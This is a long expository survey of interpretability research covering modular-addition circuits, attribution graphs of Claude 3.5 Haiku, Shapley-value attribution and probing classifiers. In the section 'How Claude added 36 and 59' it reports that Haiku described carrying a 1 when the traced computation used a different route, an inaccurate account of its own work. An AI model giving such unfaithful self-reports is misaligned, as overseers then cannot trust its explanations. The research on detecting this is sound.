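McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seem. They compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

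This method does not apply directly to 59, which is prime, but circles with different spacings can do something similar. Suppose the correct answer is 0. On the circle with a spacing of 17, the nearest numbers to 0 are 7 and 52. With a spacing of 3, they are 20 and 39, and with a spacing of 44, they are 4 and 55. If each circle narrows the answer down to 0 and its two neighbours, only 0 is on all three lists. The groups that real units respond to are wider and overlap more, so the network adds up evidence from many of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and found that it describes the clock networks, the pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

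They present it as a template that leaves the details open, and compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connected points that programmers can implement with different data structures. At the level of the template, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one strategy. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings, which concern the operations that carry out the strategy.

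In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at the values entering the units after the attention step. In both networks, the values belonging to one circle formed a flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. The units of the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

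Their mathematical argument starts from the observation that each unit receives roughly the sum of two waves, one in a and one in b. Let A and B be the angles of the two numbers. If both waves have the same shift φ, then

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = 2 cos((A − B)/2) · cos((A + B)/2 + φ).

The factor containing A − B also appears in the pizza formula. The clock requires units that respond only to the sum of the angles, which a unit of this kind cannot do, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

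This conclusion is about the shape of one intermediate representation. Zhong and colleagues measured how the final scores depend on the inputs, and by that measure the two networks differ greatly. If their discs are equivalent, the difference must come from another part of the computation. The evidence against a pure clock is good, but a shared disc does not show that the networks are alike at every step. Tests of use also face the more general problem of whether anyone can single out one algorithm as the network's own.

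*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes similar networks one unit at a time. Each unit adds more to the scores of some answers than others, depending on its own frequency and shift, and the sum of many units' contributions singles out the correct answer. The shift in a unit's output is twice the shift in its input, which corresponds to the angle doubling in the pizza algorithm.

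### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model, unlike a small network of this kind, can answer a question about how it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared such an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a partial trace of the model's computation. They work at Anthropic, which makes the model. They traced the computation by replacing parts of the model with a stand-in made of more readable features, then tested their findings by intervening in the original model.

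When Haiku added 36 and 59, the trace contained two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out the last digit. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

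The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, and many people use it on paper, but in the trace the 9 in 95 came from the estimate of size, not from a carried 1. Because Haiku gave this explanation in a longer conversation than the one originally traced, the researchers traced the answer again in that setting and found the same features.

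Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that people wrote those explanations, but that the model had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance. In Quine's terms, the rule Haiku stated fits its answer, but the trace suggests that the rule did not guide the calculation.

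According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a self-report counts as introspection only if, among other conditions, it is accurate and depends causally on the internal state it describes. For example, a model that has learned from its training data to call itself a transformer is right without having inspected anything. Haiku's explanation appears to be inaccurate, but accuracy alone would not have made it introspection. If Haiku had carried the 1, it might have given the same explanation because that is what people write. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether further training could make such explanations depend on the computation.

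The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger than the evidence that nothing was carried. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in academic citations. In one case, the model was about to write the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to calculate the last digit.

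The absence of a carrying step is harder to establish because the stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small part of what happens. They could have missed some process resembling a carry. Still, the trace already shows where the tens digit comes from, and Haiku's explanation leaves that out.

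### Waves and heuristics in language models

Other researchers have looked for the methods that language models use across thousands of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number a as a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

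a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the straight line represents size.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's actual activations for the right number. A general statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial by 3.1. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably does not capture everything the model represents about a number.

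Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, they found that layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, which later layers convert into an answer. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Both algorithms start from circles and end with a circle for the sum. The experiments therefore support the claim that these models use circular representations to add, but not that they multiply coordinates as the clock requires.

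Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. For instance, one unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond when a number is even or when a result has a particular remainder. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them slightly raise the score of 158.

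Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 most important units for each of the four basic operations and matched 91% of them to at least one type of heuristic. They counted a match when a unit's pattern of activity overlapped sufficiently with the heuristic's pattern. Accuracy was about 95% before they switched off any units. Switching off all the units of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and usually by less on other problems. This shows that the units matter, but the researchers acknowledge that people chose the categories, which may not be the ones that best describe the model.

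The two accounts partly describe the same units at different stages. Suppose the input to a unit is a wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks when a + b ends in 5. If the unit is active only near the peaks, it will respond to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. A researcher would find a trigonometric function by fitting the unit's input, but a rule about last digits by plotting its output. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those units' real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of the mechanism. The remaining disagreement is whether the units carry out an organised sequence of steps or just add up their separate contributions.

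Studies of longer sums have found structure that looks more like the schoolbook method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), the activations of a model adding several numbers form ten clusters, one for each digit it might write next. Each cluster divides further by the number carried into that digit's column. Some models therefore contain information about carrying, but this does not show that they use it.

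Mistakes also offer clues about how a model adds. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites tests in which language models that were good at ordinary addition failed when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A, even though order never changes a sum.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) analyses the errors three leading models from 2025 made on long additions. In most of them, the model either shifted one number relative to the other or made a carrying mistake, by carrying a 1 when the digits in a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when they added up to 10. These two kinds of error made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

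Errors on the close calls were largely consistent with a fixed probability p per close call, so a sum with n close calls would be correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02 and n = 20, that is 67%. We would expect errors at 9 and 10 from a model that estimates whether a column reaches 10, because a small error in the estimate matters only near the boundary. There is no obvious reason why a model that looked up every pair of digits in an exact table would fail there. But a schoolbook procedure that sometimes misread the carry into a column would also fail at 9, so the errors alone do not identify the method.

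## Shapley values: crediting features the model never reads

The studies of addition looked for the steps inside a network. Someone refused a bank loan usually just wants to know how much each fact in the application counted towards the refusal. Feature attribution methods address this by assigning a number to each input feature, such as age or income. These numbers normally add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output.

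A popular way of calculating them comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. The members join one at a time, in every possible order, and each is credited with the average rise in earnings at the moment of joining. For feature i out of n features, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

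The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the value produced by the features in S alone. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of these properties. The credits add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal credit, a member who never adds anything gets none, and when two games are combined, each member's credit is the sum of its credits in the separate games. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the method into wide use in machine learning with their 2017 software SHAP.

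### What stands in for a missing feature

It is easy to imagine a team with one member absent, but most models cannot run with one of their inputs missing. To find v(S), researchers therefore fix the features in S, fill in the others many times and average the model's outputs. They can fill them in by two different rules:

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

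Suppose the only known feature is a height of 190 cm. The observational rule fills in weights typical of people that tall, while the interventional rule fills in weights from the whole population, which breaks the dependence between height and weight. Observational values are also called "conditional" or "on-manifold", and interventional values are also called "marginal" or "off-manifold". When the features are independent, the two rules give the same answer.

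For example, the model f(x) = x1 ignores x2. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Given only x2 = 1, the expected value of x1 is 0.8, so the observational v is 0.8. Under the interventional rule, the expected value of x1 stays at its overall average of 0, so v is 0.

| Known features | Observational v | Interventional v |
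|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.8 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature's credit is its average contribution over the two orders of joining. In the observational column, x2 adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its credit is 0.4. The feature x1 adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.6. The model ignores x2, yet x2 gets 40% of the observational credit. The interventional credits are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

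For the input (0, 1), the model outputs 0, which is also its average, so there is no difference to attribute to the features. Both interventional values are 0, but the observational values are −0.4 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. If the correlation were 1, the observational values for (1, 1) would be 0.5 each, and a model that output x2 instead would get the same values.

### The case for the model

Giving credit to x2 is consistent with Shapley's rule that a member who adds nothing gets nothing, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The rule is about v, and in the observational game knowing x2 raises v from 0 to 0.8. Shapley's proof gives a unique division of credit once v is fixed, but it does not help anyone choose v. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore apply the requirement to the model itself. Under their dummy axiom, a feature must get zero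 credit if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. Of the two kinds of Shapley value, only interventional values satisfy this axiom.

Sundararajan and Najmi examined a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data with ten features for each of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but observational Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor who has forbidden a model to use some feature could wrongly conclude from such values that the model uses it.

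Observational values are also hard to estimate, because few people in a dataset share the same measurements. If each of a patient's measurements is unique, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient to average over. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and because each of the ten features is added first equally often, they all get equal credit regardless of what the model does. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over similar patients, but the values then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

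In 2020 Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, described the choice as one between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". In one example, they used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, its interventional value was zero, but it received observational credit, and the other features' observational credit shrank. BMI received this credit because knowing it helps predict waist circumference, and so the model's output. Observational credit therefore depends partly on which features the researcher lists, even if the model never receives them.

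Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

With this kind of model, the result follows from the arithmetic. The logarithm of the predicted odds is a weighted sum of the features, and the interventional value of a feature is

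φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average removes exactly this amount, so starting with the largest value must be the fastest way down. The experiment is a good illustration of why interventional values suit the applicant, but it could hardly have come out differently. It is also only about predicted risk. An applicant who follows the ranking may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

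In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also argue that attributions should be true to the model, and that highlighting features "completely ignored by the model" would make an explanation undeniably bad. To test several methods, they randomly gave bird photographs one of two labels, then altered the photographs with one of those labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. An accurate network had to rely on the alteration, since nothing else predicted the label. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69% of its credit on the areas that the alterations affected, which made up 40% of the image, so a method meant to be true to the model can still produce estimates that are not.

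Even exact interventional values do not describe how a model computes its outputs, because they depend only on the outputs themselves. Models A and D have identical values because both return x1, though they compute it in different steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among its features, separates the question of which features mattered from the question of what the model computes.

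### Impossible inputs

The main objection to interventional values is that they require running the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a toddler's weight with a basketball player's height. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with a handwritten digit. Keeping some of its pixels and taking the rest from other digits usually produces an image that does not look like a digit. The model was not trained on such images, so its outputs for them may be erratic, yet these outputs help determine how much credit each pixel receives.

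To test how much this matters, they made artificial data in which ordinary examples had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a detector that found the outliers with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most noise. The observational explanations were wrong much less often. The interventional rule had created outliers of its own by filling in features without regard to one another.

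This is good evidence that impossible inputs can distort attributions. However, Frye and colleagues compared the explanations with the rule that generated the outliers. A detector can be accurate without giving the first five features equal weight, so an explanation that described it correctly could fail their test.

Frye and colleagues also argue that interventional values can hide a model's bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The second version made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional value for sex was zero. The observational values were similar for both versions. They see the zero as a failure because they reason that two models that behave alike on real people must have the same bias.

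For an auditor, the interventional value is relevant if the law forbids a program from using the entry for sex, and it is correctly zero. If the concern is that the program's decisions differ between men and women, the observational value is more informative because it also reflects what other entries reveal about a person's sex. But it can't distinguish whether the program gets this information from the entry for sex or from the others.

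*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on inputs that resemble the data. This prevents erratic behaviour elsewhere from affecting the credit. But if x1 and x2 always agree in the data, any method that excludes inputs where they differ has to give the same explanation for a model that outputs x1 as for one that outputs x2.

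There is still no agreed default rule. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software use the interventional rule, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes observational values as the standard. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and in a ten-item checklist they ask researchers to state which rule they used.

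The reference input also belongs on the checklist, because it can change how credit is divided. Suppose f(x) = x1 · x2 and the input is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets half the credit, but with (1, 0), x2 gets all of it because only x2 differs between the reference and the input.

### Why a scientist might prefer the data

A scientist often trains a model only as a means of studying something else, such as a disease. Frye and colleagues show why observational values can serve this purpose. Suppose a model is as good as possible, so that f(x) is the true probability of the label y for every input. Averaging f over the likely values of the missing features gives

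v(S) = p(y | x_S),

which is the true probability of y given the known features. The model has disappeared from the formula, and the credit depends only on how well each feature predicts the label.

They checked this with a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and credited each feature with the accuracy it added on average. These credits agreed with the observational values of the original forest, so the values from one model could estimate how useful each feature would be to many models, including those trained on that feature alone.

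Chen and colleagues made a similar case using real gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the causes and set each patient's response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. A cause that it drops has an interventional value of zero. Observational values share the credit among the correlated genes, and a ranking based on them included more of the 40 causes at every cutoff than one based on interventional values.

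Correlated features share credit, which brings their observational Shapley values closer together. With weights of 2 and 3, a correlation of 0.8 and an input one unit above average on both features, the interventional values are 2 and 3, but the observational values are 2.4 and 2.6.

Training a different model can have much the same effect as using observational values. Chen and colleagues also trained an Elastic Net, whose penalty lets correlated genes share weight. Its interventional values recovered more of the causes than Lasso's did, and about as many as Lasso's observational values. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. In this case, an explanation true to the model was also useful for learning about the data, because the model itself spread weight across correlated genes.

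Neither approach can distinguish a causal gene from one that is only correlated with it, so the rankings are best suited to choosing which genes to test next. Researchers are still discussing which measure is right for gene data. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes a version of Shapley values that changes with the correlation between variables. In its worked example, interventional values equal each variable's own term in the model.

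Observational values can also mislead about causes when there are only two features. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) describe a diabetes test that measures blood glucose after breakfast. In their example, glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A reading of 125 is the expected result for a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate, but for a patient who ate only 20 units, it implies about a 96% probability of diabetes.

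A large breakfast therefore gets negative credit for diabetes, as if it offered protection. This credit is right about prediction, since a good diagnostic model should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, but breakfast does not prevent the disease. Martin and Haufe correct this by intervening on the other features instead of observing them. Their interventions are on variables in the world, such as the patient's glucose, whereas the usual interventional Shapley values are computed by changing numbers entered into a program. Breakfast then gets no credit. However, the method requires knowledge of what causes what, which data alone generally cannot supply.

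### Accurate models that disagree

Treating one model's attributions as facts about the data is risky if another model would rank the features differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens across 24 datasets and five types of model, four based on decision trees and one linear (logistic regression). It compared SHAP values between pairs of models, using only inputs that all five models labelled the same way. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

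The differences extended to the top-ranked features. Among defendants whom both models rated at high risk of reoffending, prior convictions received the most credit in XGBoost, a tree model, and age received the most in logistic regression. In census data, the top features for predicting income were marital status, relationship and occupation in XGBoost, and education, sex and age in logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would be concerned by the explanation of the logistic regression but not by that of XGBoost.

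Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, because trees can represent interactions between features that a linear model cannot. This is plausible, but several details weaken the evidence:

- The models agreed on the label and not necessarily on its probability, and logistic regression was slightly less accurate on average (79% compared with about 82%).
- The tree models and logistic regression had different SHAP estimators, which may account for part of the gap.
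- In a follow-up experiment, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a perfect correlation of 1.000, which suggests that changing the seed had no effect on the model.
- Neural networks often disagreed with one another, with 34.4% of their comparisons below the threshold.

Such disagreement need not be an error when the goal is to explain a particular model, because each attribution may be correct for its own model. But it is a problem for someone who wants to learn about the data, because at most one of two conflicting rankings can be right about which feature matters most.

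Some of these conflicts may have no solution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete (ranking every pair). Its proof extends to observational values when two features have equal effects and matching causal roles. In that case, reporting a tie would be more accurate than ranking one above the other.

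### Attributions without access to the model

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, go further and estimate attributions without running the model. Their system receives only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. Models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so Fonseca and Stoyanovich say the system aims to be true to the data, which they consider the only coherent goal without access to the model.

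ExplainerPFN learned entirely from artificial examples. For each one, its developers generated a random network of causes, used it to produce a table of data, trained a small neural network on the table and calculated the neural network's Shapley values. ExplainerPFN learned to predict these values from the inputs and the neural network's predictions. Given a new table of inputs and predictions, it estimates the average attribution across the models that could plausibly have made those predictions.

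Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, always agree and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that reads only one of them outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), which is ½ above its average. The interventional values are then ½ for the feature the model reads and 0 for the other. Averaging over the two possibilities, someone who considers them equally likely will estimate ¼ for each feature, and these are also the observational values whichever feature the model reads. The estimate is a reasonable summary of what that person knows, but it is wrong as a description of either model.

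Fonseca and Stoyanovich compared ExplainerPFN's attributions with SHAP values calculated from the actual models. For random forests on 11 real datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. ExplainerPFN often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and it did worse on tables with many features. A low correlation is hard to interpret because the SHAP values come from one particular model, while ExplainerPFN is designed to estimate an average over many models.

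Even limited access to the model can help a lot. On one dataset, ExplainerPFN's correlation was 0.40, while a system given ten genuine SHAP explanations of the model reached 0.96. ExplainerPFN did better on some other datasets.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich hope to help people such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's secret model. But if income and savings always rise and fall together in the bank's records, the applicant cannot learn from ExplainerPFN which of the two to raise.

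## Probing classifiers: information that is present but not used

Researchers with full access to a network usually look for a property in its activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from those activations. People have used probes to look for grammar in language models, speakers' identities in speech models, and the positions of the pieces in a network trained on Othello games.

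To probe a language model for tense, for example, researchers run thousands of sentences through it and record its activations at one layer. They label each sentence as past or present, train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new sentences. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and training adjusts w and b. The probe answers "past" if the result is positive and "present" if it is negative.

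Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The activations must then contain information about tense, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. But the model may never use that information. The probe's accuracy can't show whether it does, because the accuracy would be the same if someone deleted all the model's later layers.

### Why unused information survives

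A network's activations are computed from its input and often keep most of the information in it, including information the network doesn't use. For example, a network's first layer might copy two inputs, x1 and x2, and its second layer might output 1·x1 + 0·x2. Even if the inputs vary independently, a probe on the first layer can read x2 perfectly by giving it a weight of 1 and ignoring x1, yet x2 has no effect on the output. Training does not push the first layer to erase x2, because the zero weight in the second layer already prevents x2 from causing errors.

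Transformers are especially likely to carry unused information. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) note in *What do your logits know?* that this design tends to work against compression. They add that a general-purpose model has to support follow-up questions that nobody knows in advance.

Researchers showed models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, linear probes on the activations identified the size of the object named in the question with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes also estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for a baseline guess, although no question concerned those objects. When the probes received only the model's scores for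 "Yes" and "No", their accuracy for size fell to 56% and their average error for the number of objects rose to 1.78. Most of this information was in the activations but hardly affected the answer.

### Checking that the probe has not memorised the answers

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

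| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. The smaller probes were about as accurate on the real task with less capacity to memorise, which is the main argument for keeping probes simple. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

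Other researchers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task does not resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but the task always gives it the same random tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can easily game either measure alone.

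*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes another approach, measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the probe and the labels to someone who already has the activations. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites an example from that work. At one layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the control task's random labels took 470.

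*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks to check probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. The paper therefore compares the probes with control probes trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

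Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. That is reasonable, but it does not show whether the model uses the property. In the tiny network above, the probe for x2 is as simple as a probe can be, and its result does not depend on memorisation.

### Properties the task did not need

Networks also retain information that could not have helped with the task they were trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used two training sets of about 70,000 sentence pairs each. In one, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. The other was a sample of ordinary pairs. For one type of network, a probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after training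 on the past-tense set and 82.9% after training on the ordinary set. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of this information came from word embeddings, lists of numbers representing each word that were learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% but was again similar for both kinds of training. They also trained networks on an artificial task, classifying whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer units.

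These experiments show that a probe can detect a property that is useless to the network, but not how often this happens after ordinary training. When a network is trained only on past-tense sentences, using tense doesn't improve its performance, but nothing in training pushes it to discard information about tense.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by removing a property from a model's activations and checking whether its answers got worse. If a linear probe has weights w, scaled to length 1, then

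h′ = h − (w · h) w

removes the direction that the probe reads. Since other directions may contain the same property, they trained a new probe on h′, removed its direction as well, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this method to the last layer of BERT, which then predicted the word at each position. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

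| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
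| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

With no information removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the words were visible in its input. Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

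That correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result because it rests on only six properties. With so few, a rank correlation must be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. The number of directions removed also differed between properties. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm.

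The result for phrase boundaries also depended on the task. When the researchers hid each word and BERT had to predict it from context, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. This suggests that BERT used that information a little in this task.

### How removal can mislead

Removing a property may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to that property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for one property may also rely on features of another, correlated property. This can happen even if the first property's features would give perfect accuracy alone, because using both can separate the probe's two classes by a wider margin. Removing the probe's direction then damages the second property too.

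Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first for a person's profession and the second for gender, and the model's answer depends only on whether the first is positive. A good probe for gender would use the direction (0, 1), but if the two properties are correlated in the data, training may produce (0.6, 0.8) instead. For a person with the activation (1, 2), the probe's reading is 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.2, and removing its direction gives

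(1, 2) − 2.2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24).

The first coordinate has changed sign, so the model's answer changes. A person of the same profession but the other gender, with the activation (1, −2), ends up at (1.6, −1.2), and the answer for that person stays the same. The model did not use gender until the removal mixed it into the first coordinate, but a researcher who saw the answers change would conclude that the model had relied on it. Removing random directions would not reveal the mistake, since a random direction in a large network is unlikely to interfere with profession as much.

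Better methods can remove information more precisely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two newer ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than applying the original procedure, a result that would count as no evidence that the network uses the information. This never happened with the newer methods.

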